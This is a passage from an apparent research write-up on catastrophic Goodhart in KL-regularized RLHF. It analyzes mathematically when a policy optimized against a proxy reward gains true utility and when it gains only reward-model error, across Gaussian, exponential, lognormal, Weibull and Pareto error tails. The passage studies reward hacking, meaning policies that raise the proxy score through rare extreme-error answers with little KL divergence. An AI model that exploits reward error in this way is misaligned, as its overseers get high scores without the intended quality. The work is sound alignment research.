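A bounded utility limits the true gain, whatever the error. Suppose that V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that the base policy is correct 20% of the time, and that the error is Gaussian with variance 9. At β = 1, the tilted policy is correct 40% of the time, at a divergence of 4.6 nats. At β = 1/3, it is correct 83% of the time, but the divergence is 41.4 nats, only 0.9 of which comes from the utility. Lowering β further brings the policy closer to 100% correct, but nearly all the additional divergence comes from the error.

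### Unlimited true gain: Theorem 4

In Theorem 4, the result introduced in the previous section, Kwa and colleagues show that the expected true utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The theorem requires V and X to be light-tailed and independent, V to have no upper bound, and U to have a continuous distribution. The paper's formal statement of the theorem omits the independence condition, but its discussion of limitations includes it, as does *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online version of the paper.

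The limit requires tails that decay faster than any exponential. For example, if V is a standard Gaussian and X is exponential with mean 1, an optimal policy exists only for β above 1. The true gain is then 1/β, so it stays below 1.

The printed proof is also circular, because its last step assumes that the expected true utility is infinite. With the stronger assumption, factorization gives a short proof. Since V has no upper bound, the base policy sometimes produces answers with V above c + 1, for any level c. The tilt multiplies the odds of these answers relative to those with V below c by at least exp(s), so the probability of V below c tends to zero. The answers that remain below c are, on average, no worse than the base policy's answers below c, so their contribution to the expected utility also vanishes. The expected utility therefore ends up at c or higher for every c, which means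 it grows without bound.

### Selecting answers above a threshold: Theorem 6

Theorem 6 replaces the KL penalty with a simpler form of optimization, which samples from the base policy and keeps only answers with U above a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

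P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

It concludes that the expected true utility of the remaining answers grows without limit as t rises. V may even be heavy-tailed, in which case the exponential tilt would not exist.

The condition on X means that, for large t, errors above t + 1 are far rarer than errors above t. For a standard Gaussian, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.0034 at t = 5. For an exponential error with mean 1, it is 0.37 at every positive t, so the theorem does not apply.

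The proof compares answers with V above c + 1 to answers with V below c. The better answers need at least one point less error to pass the threshold, which makes them far more likely to pass when the threshold is high.

A tail can be super-exponentially light and still fail the condition if it falls in large jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier online version of the theorem, warns that the limit may then not exist. For example, let X take only the values 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., with probabilities proportional to exp(−x²/10), and let V be a standard Gaussian. At t = 100, most answers above the threshold have X = 64, so V must be at least 36. At t = 120, most have X = 128, and the expected true utility drops back to about zero. This rise and fall repeats at ever higher thresholds. Under a KL penalty, the true gain with the same error is 1/β, so it does not rise and fall in this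 way.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* also proves that when the error is independent of true utility, selecting answers whose score U exceeds a threshold never lowers expected true utility. This holds for any error distribution, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

### When utility and error depend on each other

All these guarantees rely on independence, which is hard to justify for extreme answers. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* introduced the threshold model, and a critic in its online discussion gives the example of smiling faces, which normally indicate happy people but would not in a world full of artificial faces. The critic expects a proxy to be accurate in the ordinary situations for which people chose it and possibly unrelated to the goal elsewhere, which is unlike independent noise.

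Light tails do not solve this problem, even if the measurement is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote where true utility V is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The average error is therefore zero at every value of V.

The paper gives 0 as the limit of the expected true utility as the threshold on U rises, but direct calculation gives 1. To reach a high threshold t without error, V must exceed t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). An answer with V near 1 needs an error of about t − 1, which has a far larger probability of roughly exp(−(t − 1)²/8). Almost all answers above the threshold therefore have V between −1 and 1. Within that range, a higher V requires a smaller error, which is more probable. This advantage grows with t, so V concentrates near 1. The expected value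 of V is 0.57 at t = 10, 0.89 at t = 40 and 0.96 at t = 100.

The footnote's main point still holds after the correction because the true gain stays bounded. The true gain under the exponential tilt has the same limit. At β = 0.2, it is 0.77, whereas it would be 5 if the error had variance 4 at every level of V.

This result is surprising because the dependent error is never more variable than the independent one, and for very good answers it is zero. The dependent error also gives a higher correlation between proxy and true utility under the base policy, 0.52 instead of 0.45. But with an independent error, some excellent answers are overrated as much as mediocre ones, so they stay competitive at high scores. With the dependent error in the footnote's example, only mediocre answers are overrated. Success with light-tailed errors can be fragile for this reason, according to a comment in the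 discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study utility and error that are jointly Gaussian but correlated. If c is their covariance, the expected true utility above a high threshold t is about

t · (var V + c) / (var V + var X + 2c).

They assume V has larger variance than X, which makes this expression positive. But the correlation between score and true utility tends to zero among the answers above the threshold. They call this outcome benign because the average answer keeps improving, even though the score becomes useless for ranking the answers that remain.

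Without their assumption about the variances, the true gain under the tilt, (var V + c)/β, can be negative. With var V = 1, var X = 9 and c = −2, a budget of 8 nats raises the proxy reward by 9.8 and lowers the true utility by 1.6, and a larger budget lowers the true utility further. Here, the proxy and the true utility are negatively correlated under the base policy, so ordinary samples could reveal the problem. In the footnote's example, the correlation is positive, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

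## Exponential-tailed errors and the critical penalty coefficient

If the error has an exponential tail, an optimal policy exists only when the penalty coefficient β is above a critical value. As β falls towards that value, the proxy reward grows without bound, but the true gain approaches a finite upper limit.

### Tilting an exponential error

Let X have an exponential distribution with rate r, so its density is r · exp(−rx) for positive x and its mean is 1/r. A tilt of strength s multiplies the density by exp(sx), so the result is proportional to exp(−(r − s)x). If s is below r, this is an exponential distribution with the lower rate r − s. *What's in a ball?* (2015) notes the same pattern in worst-case analysis, where a KL constraint turns an exponential distribution into another exponential and a normal into another normal.

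If s ≥ r, the product no longer decays and its integral is infinite. Since s = 1/β, the tilt exists only for β above 1/r, the critical penalty coefficient. Whether the integral is finite depends only on the tail, so a gamma, logistic or Laplace error whose tail decays at rate r has the same critical value.

Above the critical value, the tilted error has

mean = 1/(r − s)

KL divergence = ln( (r − s)/r ) + r/(r − s) − 1.

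The following table adds an independent, standard Gaussian true utility V and sets r = 1, so the critical coefficient is 1.

| s | β | Expected error | Rise in proxy reward | True gain | KL due to error (nats) | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 6.70 | 7.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 | 99.99 | 0.99 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

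Between the last two rows, β falls by about a tenth. The proxy reward rises by another 90 points, but only 0.09 points of that increase are true utility.

### The ceiling on true gain

With independent V and X, the true gain at tilt strength s is K_V′(s) − E₀[V], which increases with s. An exponential error keeps s below r, so the true gain stays below

K_V′(r) − E₀[V].

If V is Gaussian, the ceiling is r · var V. Doubling the average error halves r, and so halves the ceiling.

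An exponential error with a standard deviation of 3, the value used in the previous section, has r = 1/3, so a standard Gaussian utility can gain at most 0.33. At KL budgets of 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 nats, the true gain is 0.19, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.32. A Gaussian error with the same standard deviation allows a larger gain even at 0.5 nats, and one about eight times as large at 32 nats.

The ceiling can also be well below the best possible outcome when the utility is bounded. In the previous section's example, where the base policy is correct 20% of the time, an exponential error with rate 1 would limit the tilted policy to being correct about 40% of the time, and an error with rate 3 would limit it to about 83%.

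### Selecting high-scoring answers

Selecting answers with U above a threshold t leads to the same ceiling. Theorem 6 does not cover exponential errors, but the proof of a related theorem by Kwa and colleagues contains a useful formula. Among the answers that pass the threshold, the density of V is proportional to

f(v) · P(X > t − v),

where f is the density of V under the base policy. For an exponential error and v below t, the second factor equals exp(−rt) · exp(rv). The term exp(−rt) is the same for every answer, so selection tilts V with a strength of exactly r. Only answers with V above t escape this rule, and they become negligible as t rises if V has a lighter tail than the error.

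For a standard Gaussian V and r = 1, the average V among the selected answers is 0.66 at t = 1, 0.89 at t = 2 and 0.98 at t = 3. At t = 5 it is within 0.0001 of the ceiling of 1.

Selection approaches the ceiling at a much smaller divergence than tilting does. At t = 5, the selected answers have a divergence of 4.5 nats from the base policy, a true gain of 1.00 and a proxy reward 5.0 points above the base policy's. The tilt with the same divergence raises the proxy reward by 6.95 points but has a true gain of 0.86. The tilt is optimal for the proxy, and its higher proxy reward here comes from larger errors.

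### True utility with an exponential tail

The ceiling exists because a Gaussian utility has a lighter tail than the error. If V is also exponential, with rate q, the result depends on which rate is smaller. The tilt requires s to be below both q and r, so the critical coefficient is the larger of 1/q and 1/r. In the table, r is still 1.

| Rate q of the true utility | Critical β | Expected V as β approaches the critical value | Expected X |
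|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | grows without limit | rises from 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | grows without limit | grows without limit, always equal to expected V |
| 2 | 1 | rises from 0.5 to 1 | grows without limit |

In the first row, the utility has the heavier tail, so the error reaches a ceiling. In the second row, every increase in the proxy reward is half utility and half error. In the third row, the true gain never exceeds 0.5.

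The change from the second row to the third is less abrupt than it looks in the table. With q = 1.1, the true gain is capped, but only at 9.1 points. At s = 0.9, the expected utility is 5, compared with 10 when q = 1. A slight difference between the two rates matters only under strong optimization, and it would be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary answers.

When the utility has the heavier tail, the absence of an optimal policy need not be a bad sign. Applied to the error alone, the formula for the highest value of the objective shows that no policy can make E_π[X] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) larger than β · ln E₀[exp(X/β)]. It follows that for every policy

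E_π[V] ≥ J(π) − β · ln E₀[exp(X/β)],

where J is the penalized objective. If the last term is finite, a policy can raise the objective without limit only by raising the true utility without limit. This argument does not assume independence. In the first row of the table, it applies to every β between 1 and 2, where no optimal policy exists but the error still has a finite exponential moment.

### Below the critical coefficient

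Once β is below 1/r, a policy can raise the objective without limit through error alone. Consider a policy that draws only from answers with X above n, in the same proportions as the base policy. Its divergence is rn and its average error is n + 1/r. If V is independent of X, the objective is therefore

E₀[V] + 1/r + (1 − βr) · n.

With r = 1 and β = 0.5, each unit increase in n raises the objective by 0.5, while the true gain stays at zero.

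The objective alone places no lower limit on the true utility, because worse policies can score just as well. For example, lowering the average of a standard Gaussian V by 5 points requires a KL divergence of 12.5 nats, so at β = 0.5 it reduces the objective by 5 directly and by another 6.25 through the penalty. Raising n by 22.5 makes up the whole loss.

Even when the objective is unbounded, training need not lose the true gain it has already made. Suppose that throughout training the policy has the highest expected reward possible at its current divergence from the base policy. It is then a tilt with some strength s below r, and one more nat of divergence raises the expected reward by about 1/s. This increase falls towards 1/r as training continues but always stays above it. If β is below 1/r, each further nat therefore adds more reward than penalty, so the divergence keeps growing and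 the true gain rises towards the ceiling. Whether a real training algorithm stays close to this path depends on how it searches for better answers.

At exactly β = 1/r, the objective is still unbounded, but it grows very slowly as the tilt gets stronger. If r = 1 and we count only the error, the objective is 5.6 at a tilt strength of 0.99 and only 10.2 at 0.9999.

### Why a KL budget always has a solution

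A KL budget does not have this problem when the error is purely exponential. As s goes from 0 to r, the divergence of the tilt rises continuously from zero to infinity, so for any given budget exactly one tilt has that divergence, and it is optimal. With r = 1 and no variation in V, the largest average error is 13.6 at a budget of 10 nats and 105.7 at 100 nats. It grows roughly in proportion to the budget, whereas for a standard Gaussian error it grows with the square root of the budget and reaches 14.1 at 100 nats.

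Adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target works much the same way, because the optimal policy for any finite target corresponds to a β above the critical value. But the divergence is very sensitive to β near that value. In the first table, a target of 7.1 nats corresponds to β = 1.11 and a target of 94.9 nats to β = 1.01. If the adjustment takes β below 1, training no longer has an optimal policy to approach, and the divergence can keep rising until β increases again.

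### Reward units and the size of β

Whether a value such as β = 0.1 is weak or strong regularization depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 divides the rate r by 10 and multiplies the critical coefficient by 10. If β is also multiplied by 10, the optimal policy does not change.

Under Bradley–Terry training, a one-point advantage means the model predicts odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Suppose the scores keep this scale and have an exponential tail with rate r. At β = 0.1, an optimal policy exists only if r is above 10, so each one-point rise in a high threshold must make answers above it at least 22,000 times rarer. At β = 1, they need to become only about 2.7 times rarer. Rescaling the scores before reinforcement learning changes both requirements.

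Developers can estimate the critical coefficient, 1/r, from a sample of scored answers. In an exponential distribution, the values above any threshold exceed it by 1/r on average. If the answers that score above 3 have an average score of 3.4, the estimate is 0.4. A β of 0.5 would then be above the critical value and a β of 0.1 well below it.

The estimate is reliable only over the range of scores in the sample. Strong optimization moves the policy beyond that range, where the tail may become lighter or heavier. If a language model has finitely many possible answers, their scores have a maximum, so an optimal policy exists at every β. Below the critical value, however, that policy can concentrate on the few highest-scoring answers.

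### A borderline tail with no best policy

The reward with density proportional to exp(−x)/x⁴, in an earlier section, had no best policy for large KL budgets. To see when this happens, suppose that the density of X for positive x is proportional to

exp(−rx) · (1 + x)^(−p).

The critical coefficient is 1/r for every p, because the power of 1 + x cannot make the exponential moment finite for any s > r. At s = r, the tilt cancels the exponential factor and leaves only (1 + x)^(−p), so p determines whether the tilted distribution exists and has a finite mean.

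| Power p | Boundary tilt (s = r) | Penalty with β = 1/r | KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less, including the exponential (p = 0) | does not exist | objective has no upper limit | every budget has a best policy |
| above 1, up to 2 | exists, with infinite mean | objective has an upper limit that no policy reaches | every budget has a best policy |
| above 2 | exists, with finite mean | boundary tilt is optimal | large budgets have no best policy |

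When r = 1 and p = 3, the base policy has an average error of 0.354. The boundary tilt has density 2/(1 + x)³, a mean m of 1 and a divergence d* of 0.483 nats from the base policy. No stronger tilt exists, so a budget of 2 nats leaves about 1.5 nats that no tilt can use.

Other policies can use them. Write τ for the boundary tilt. For any policy π with a finite average error and a finite divergence from the base policy, taking logarithms of the tilt formula gives

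E_π[X] = m + ( KL(π ‖ π₀) − d* − KL(π ‖ τ) ) / r.

Within a budget of d nats, the average error therefore cannot exceed m + (d − d*)/r. A policy could reach this bound only if it had zero divergence from τ, but τ has an average error of only m, so no policy reaches the bound when the budget is above d*.

Policies can still come arbitrarily close, because the error is heavy-tailed under τ. With p = 3, the error exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)², and with a heavy tail, a tiny extra divergence can raise the average error by any amount. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) uses this argument for KL budgets larger than the divergence of any tilt.

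Each policy in the next table follows τ almost all the time and otherwise samples from τ restricted to answers with errors above x. Each has a divergence of exactly 2 nats from the base policy, and the limit on the average error is 2.5169.

| x | Added probability of errors above x | Average error | Divergence from τ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75% | 2.4915 | 0.0254 |
| 10,000 | 0.0076% | 2.5163 | 0.0006 |
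| 1,000,000 | 0.000076% | 2.5169 | 0.00001 |

Each row improves on the one before because its extreme errors are rarer and larger. In the last row, fewer than one answer in a million accounts for about 60% of the average error. A developer who inspected a few thousand answers would probably see only the boundary tilt.

Any near-optimal policy must be close to the boundary tilt. Csiszár and Breuer (2015) prove a bound in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* which implies, in this setting, that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the limit, its divergence from the boundary tilt is at most rε.

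This result also determines the true gain. If we add an independent standard Gaussian V to the example, the boundary tilt raises the average of V by 1, the same ceiling as before, and its divergence from the base policy is 0.483 + 0.5 = 0.983 nats. The true gain therefore reaches the ceiling at less than one nat, whereas with a purely exponential error it only approaches the ceiling as the budget grows. With a larger budget, near-optimal policies approach the boundary tilt. V is light-tailed under that tilt, and Kwa and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a vanishing divergence changes the mean of a light-tailed variable only by a vanishing amount. Each further nat therefore adds one point of proxy reward, which in the limit consists entirely of error.

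### I-projections and non-steep families

Information theorists knew about this failure long before RLHF, from a related problem. They look for the smallest divergence at which the expected reward reaches a required level b, rather than the largest expected reward within a KL budget. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, calls the solution to such a problem the I-projection of the base distribution onto the set of permitted distributions.

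*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) shows that the smallest divergence is the supremum of sb − K(s) over s, even if no tilt has the required mean. For a borderline tail and b above m, the supremum is attained at s = r. The divergence is then rb − K(r), so each additional unit of expected reward requires r more nats.

Csiszár proves that an I-projection exists if the permitted set is convex, contains some distribution with a finite divergence from the base, and is closed in variation distance, meaning that a sequence of permitted distributions cannot converge to one outside the set. A set defined by a requirement on the mean of an unbounded reward may not be closed. For example, if we adjust the policies in the last table so that each has an average error of exactly 2.5, they still converge to the boundary tilt, whose average error is 1.

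Later work therefore uses a generalized I-projection, which *Chernoff's bound forms* credits to Topsøe. This is the distribution to which every sequence of permitted distributions converges if their divergences approach the minimum, even if it is not itself permitted. Csiszár developed the idea in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). According to *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021), his general results show that the generalized projection exists and has an exponential form but may violate the constraint on the mean. The boundary tilt τ is a generalized projection that violates this constraint.

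*Entropic Projections and Dominating Points* (2007) works through an example of Csiszár's that closely resembles the case p = 3. The base density is proportional to exp(−z)/(1 + z³) for positive z. An I-projection exists for required means up to 1. For any larger required mean, only the generalized projection exists, and it always has density proportional to 1/(1 + z³).

Statisticians describe the same distinction in terms of whether an exponential family is steep. The tilts of a base distribution form an exponential family with parameter s, which is steep if the expected reward grows without limit as s approaches a finite upper end of its range. The exponential error and the borderline errors with p up to 2 give steep families, so for every expected reward above the base policy's, there is a tilt that achieves it. With p above 2, the family is not steep, and no tilt has an expected reward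 above m. Dymetman proves that a tilt with the required mean is the unique I-projection, but treats whether such a tilt exists as a separate question.

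## Lognormal and Weibull errors

When the error is lognormal, or Weibull with exponent below 1, no optimal policy exists for any β, and the average error can rise without limit under any positive KL budget. When the error is exponential, an optimal policy exists as long as β is above the critical value.

### Finite moments are not enough

Both distributions have finite moments of every order. The standard lognormal has a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 4.67, and its k-th moment, E[X^k], is exp(k²/2). The Weibull error with tail exp(−√x) has a mean of 2 and a variance of 20, and its k-th moment is (2k)!.

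For a positive error, the exponential moment is a sum over all of them:

E[exp(sX)] = 1 + s · E[X] + s² · E[X²]/2! + s³ · E[X³]/3! + …

The sum is finite only if the moments grow slowly enough. For an exponential error with mean 1, the k-th moment is k!, so the terms are 1, s, s² and so on, and the sum converges for s below 1. For the Weibull error, the term containing the k-th moment is s · (4k − 2) times the previous term. For any positive s, this factor eventually exceeds 1, so the terms start to grow and the sum diverges. The lognormal's moments grow even faster, so its sum diverges too.

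The same conclusion follows from the tail function. For a positive error,

E[exp(sX)] = 1 + s · ∫ exp(sx) · P(X > x) dx,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If the tail is exp(−x^q) with q below 1, the integrand is exp(sx − x^q). Since x^q grows more slowly than any multiple of x, the exponent tends to infinity and the integral diverges. Against the lognormal density, the exponent is sx − (ln x)²/2 − ln x, which also tends to infinity for every positive s.

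The divergence can be hard to notice. With the tail exp(−√x) and β = 100, so that s = 0.01, the integrand falls to exp(−25) at x = 2,500, climbs back to 1 at x = 10,000 and reaches exp(200) at x = 40,000. A numerical integration that stopped at x = 5,000 would give an exponential moment of 1.021 and appear to have converged. An average over sampled answers would give about the same figure, because the base policy produces errors above 10,000 with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

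For this tail, the integrand returns to 1 at x = β², and the base probability of a larger error is exp(−β). A large β moves this point further out but does not restore the optimal policy. At β = 10, about one answer in 22,000 has an error beyond that point, which ordinary sampling can easily reach.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that a KL budget, however small, does not limit how high the mean can rise when the original distribution is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

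The proof first subtracts the mean error under the base policy, so that the new mean is zero. It then takes a number c above M and a threshold t above c. The new policy gives errors above t a total probability of c/t and scales down the probability of all other errors so that the total stays at one. Relative probabilities within each of the two groups don't change.

This moves a probability of c/t − P(X > t) from the lower group to the upper one, so the average error rises by

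( c/t − P(X > t) ) · ( E₀[X | X > t] − E₀[X | X ≤ t] ).

The average above t is more than t, and the average below t is at most zero, because the two must balance. Once t is large enough for c/t to exceed P(X > t), the rise is therefore at least

c − t · P(X > t).

The last term vanishes as t grows, because t · P(X > t) is no larger than the contribution of errors above t to the mean, and that contribution shrinks to zero when the mean is finite. In the limit, the average error rises by at least c.

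The divergence is easy to calculate because the ratio of new to old probability takes only two values:

KL = (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) ) + (1 − c/t) · ln( (1 − c/t) / P(X ≤ t) ).

The second term is negative when c/t exceeds P(X > t). In the first, c/t is below 1, so dropping it from the numerator only makes the term larger. This gives

KL ≤ c · ( −ln P(X > t) / t ).

The expression in brackets is the number of nats per unit of reward from an earlier section. Under Kwa and colleagues' definition of a heavy tail, P(X > t) eventually exceeds exp(−at) for every positive a. This ratio therefore eventually falls below every such a, and the divergence tends to zero.

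The staircase distribution introduced earlier does not meet that definition. Its divergence comes close to zero only at some thresholds, and the proof works if t is restricted to those thresholds. With c = 10, a threshold just below 65,536 gives a divergence of at most 0.04 nats, while a threshold of exactly 65,536 gives about 10 nats.

The construction can also make the average error grow without limit while the divergence vanishes. Kwa and colleagues show this for a Student t distribution by giving errors above t a probability of t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. For a lognormal error, a probability of t^(−0.5) works too. At t = 1,000,000, it raises the average error by about 1,080 points at a divergence of 0.09 nats. For the tail exp(−√x), the probability must fall faster than t^(−0.5) for the divergence to vanish.

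### From rewards to answers

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution over numbers, whereas a language model defines a distribution over answers and produces them one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models in Theorem 3 by multiplying the probability of every answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and new distributions is the same whether it is measured over answers or over rewards. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* proves a similar result for financial losses that depend on several risk factors, where the worst case over the factors equals the worst case over the loss alone.

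A token-by-token policy can reproduce the new distribution exactly. At each step, it multiplies a token's base probability by the average factor over the answers that could follow that token, then divides by the average over the answers that were possible before the token was chosen. This works because adding a token to a text is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem does not cover an agent whose environment responds at random, because the policy cannot change the probabilities of those responses.

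### The cost of a ten-point rise

The following table applies the construction with c = 10 to both errors.

| Error | Threshold t | New probability above t | Base probability above t | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 100 | 10% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.0 | 0.67 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10.2 | 0.092 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 10.0 | 0.0099 |
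| Lognormal | 100 | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.3 | 0.98 |
| Lognormal | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 11.2 | 0.038 |
| Lognormal | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 10.8 | 0.00086 |

The lognormal error requires more divergence than the Weibull error at t = 100 but less at t = 10,000, because its tail overtakes the Weibull's between those two values.

For comparison, raising the mean of an exponential error from 1 to 11 takes at least 7.6 nats of KL divergence. A tilt achieves this minimum, and moving the extra probability to more extreme errors increases the divergence needed for the same rise.

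The base probabilities in the table limit what the theorem means in practice. In the last Weibull row, the new policy relies on answers that the base policy produces with probability exp(−1000). Such answers can exist, since a 500-token answer whose tokens each have a log-probability of about −2 is that improbable, and Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences above 10²⁰⁰⁰. But nobody will find them by sampling from the base policy. The largest Weibull error in a billion samples would typically be about 430, and a ten-point rise that uses errors above 430 has a divergence of 0.37 nats, which is much less than 7.6 but not close to zero.

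Reinforcement learning can go further because it samples from the current policy, not only from the base policy. Suppose training has reached the policy just described, which produces errors above 430 about 2.3% of the time. Another billion samples, drawn from this policy, would typically contain an error of about 1,400, and further rounds would extend the range again. This calculation assumes a favorable case for the optimizer, in which training on the few extreme answers found in one round teaches the policy to produce the whole range of answers above the threshold. How far a real run gets depends on whether high-error answers have enough in common for the policy to learn them.

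### Tails that are almost exponential

The boundary between light and heavy tails is sharp in theory. The tails exp(−x/ln x) and exp(−x^0.99) are both heavy, because −ln P(X > x) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x, so Theorem 1 applies to both. The next table shows how far out a policy would have to go to benefit. Its third column gives the threshold at which the upper bound on the divergence needed for a ten-point rise falls to 1 nat.

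| Tail function for large x | Price at x = 1,000,000 (nats per unit) | Threshold t for a ten-point rise at 1 nat | Base probability above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0001 | about 150 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| exp(−√x) | 0.001 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| exp(−x/ln x) | 0.072 | about 22,000 | exp(−2,200) |
| exp(−x^0.99) | 0.87 | 10¹⁰⁰ | exp(−10⁹⁹) |
| exp(−x) | 1 | none | – |

At a reward of one million, an error with tail exp(−x^0.99) still requires 87% as much KL divergence per unit of reward as an exponential error. This ratio tends to zero as the reward x grows, but it reaches one half only at x = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In any optimization that could actually take place, this error behaves like an exponential one, with an effective critical coefficient slightly above 1.

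Data would also fail to distinguish the tail exp(−x^0.99) from an exponential one. The previous section's estimate of the critical coefficient uses the average excess over a threshold t, which is constant for an exponential error. For the tail exp(−√x), the average excess is 2(√t + 1), which is 8 at t = 9 and 22 at t = 100, so the estimate keeps rising and the departure from an exponential is clear. For exp(−x^0.99), the average excess rises only from 1.00 at t = 0 to about 1.04 at t = 14, which is roughly the largest error in a million samples.

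The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose an error has the tail exp(−√x) up to x = 10,000 and exp(−x/100) beyond. This error is light-tailed, with a critical coefficient of 100, so every KL budget limits how far its average can rise. A policy can still raise the average error by ten points at a divergence of 0.092 nats, as in the Weibull case, because the construction with t = 10,000 depends on the same tail probability. No feasible sample could distinguish the two errors, since they differ only in a region with a base probability of exp(−100).

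The asymptotic class of an error is therefore of little use for predicting a particular training run. The KL divergence needed to raise the reward within the range that the run can reach is more informative. In that range, a heavy-tailed error can require more KL divergence than a light-tailed one.

### The same result in robust risk measurement

Researchers in finance and insurance encountered this problem about a decade before Kwa and colleagues. They call the set of models within some KL divergence of a reference model a KL ball. Finding the worst expected loss over the ball is the same problem as finding the largest expected reward within a KL budget.

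*What's in a ball?* shows that the worst expected loss over a KL ball is always infinite for lognormal, power-law and heavy-tailed Weibull models, because even an arbitrarily small ball around one of them contains models with an infinite mean. One of its examples is a Weibull distribution fitted to a solar particle event, a hazard that engineers plan for when they design spacecraft. The fitted exponent is about 0.40, so the worst-case average severity under a KL constraint is infinite.

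Let f be the density of the reference model. Except in some irregular cases, another model has a finite KL divergence from the reference exactly when the average of −ln f(X) under that other model is finite. For an exponential reference, −ln f(x) grows in proportion to x, so the other model must have a finite mean. A Gaussian reference requires a finite second moment, a Weibull with exponent ½ requires only a finite average of √X, and a lognormal requires only a finite average of (ln X)². Many distributions with an infinite mean meet the last two conditions.

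The Pareto distribution with tail 1/x^0.8 for x above 1 has an infinite mean, but its KL divergence from the Weibull distribution with exponent ½ is only 1.51 nats. A mixture that draws from this Pareto distribution 1% of the time and from the Weibull otherwise also has an infinite mean, and by convexity its divergence from the Weibull is at most 0.015 nats. A smaller Pareto share reduces the divergence further, but the mean remains infinite.

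Theorem 1 implies the same conclusion for every heavy-tailed error with a finite mean. By Theorem 1, within any KL budget there are policies with average errors above 4, 16, 64 and so on. A mixture that follows these policies with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on also stays within the budget. Its average error is infinite because the policies contribute at least 2, 4, 8 and so on to it.

*What's in a ball?* credits three earlier works with hinting at the observation, two from 2014 and one from 2015. In one of them, *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, Glasserman and Xu (2014) look for the largest error that a limited departure from a baseline model could cause in a risk measurement. For heavy-tailed baselines, they propose replacing KL divergence with a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more strongly.

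Later work put numbers on how much a KL ball allows. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, derive the highest probability of exceeding a level x that any model in the ball can have. For a ball of d nats and large x, their formula reduces to about

d / ( −ln P(X > x) ).

If the reference distribution of the error has a power-law tail, the probability of errors above x that a KL budget of d nats allows falls only like 1/ln x. If the tail is exp(−√x), this probability falls like d/√x, so a budget of 0.1 nats allows errors above 10,000 about 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the probability by x gives the approximate contribution of such errors to the mean, which is d divided by the KL divergence needed per unit of mean error. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed per unit gets arbitrarily close to zero at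 large x, so this contribution has no upper limit.

The result means different things in risk management and RLHF. A risk manager uses the ball to represent models that might be true. *What's in a ball?* calls the infinite-mean models implausible and the resulting analysis overly pessimistic. In RLHF, the ball contains policies that training could produce, and training searches it for the ones with the highest reward. There is no reason to expect an optimizer to avoid a policy because it would be an implausible description of the world.

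Some earlier authors proposed cutting off the reference model at a maximum loss. This makes the worst case finite, but *What's in a ball?* objects that the cut-off is always somewhat arbitrary. The choice of cut-off also has a large effect on the result. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the average of the Weibull error with exponent ½ can rise by about 11 points if we cap the error at 10,000 and by about 100 if we cap it at 1,000,000, although the two capped errors differ with a probability of only exp(−100) under the base policy.

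## Pareto-tailed errors and the loss of true gain

When the error has a power-law tail, a policy can raise the proxy reward arbitrarily far with almost no KL divergence, but such a policy cannot improve a light-tailed true utility by much. No policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, and policies with equally high objective values can differ widely in true utility, so the true gain depends on which one the optimization reaches.

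In the running example, the error has tail function 1/x³ for x above 1, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The true utility V is a standard Gaussian, independent of the error except where stated.

### Little divergence, little change in true utility

The construction behind Theorem 1 gives errors above a threshold t a total probability of c/t. The table applies it with c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in average V |
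|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The theorem guarantees a rise of about 10. The actual rise is about 15 because errors above t average 1.5t.

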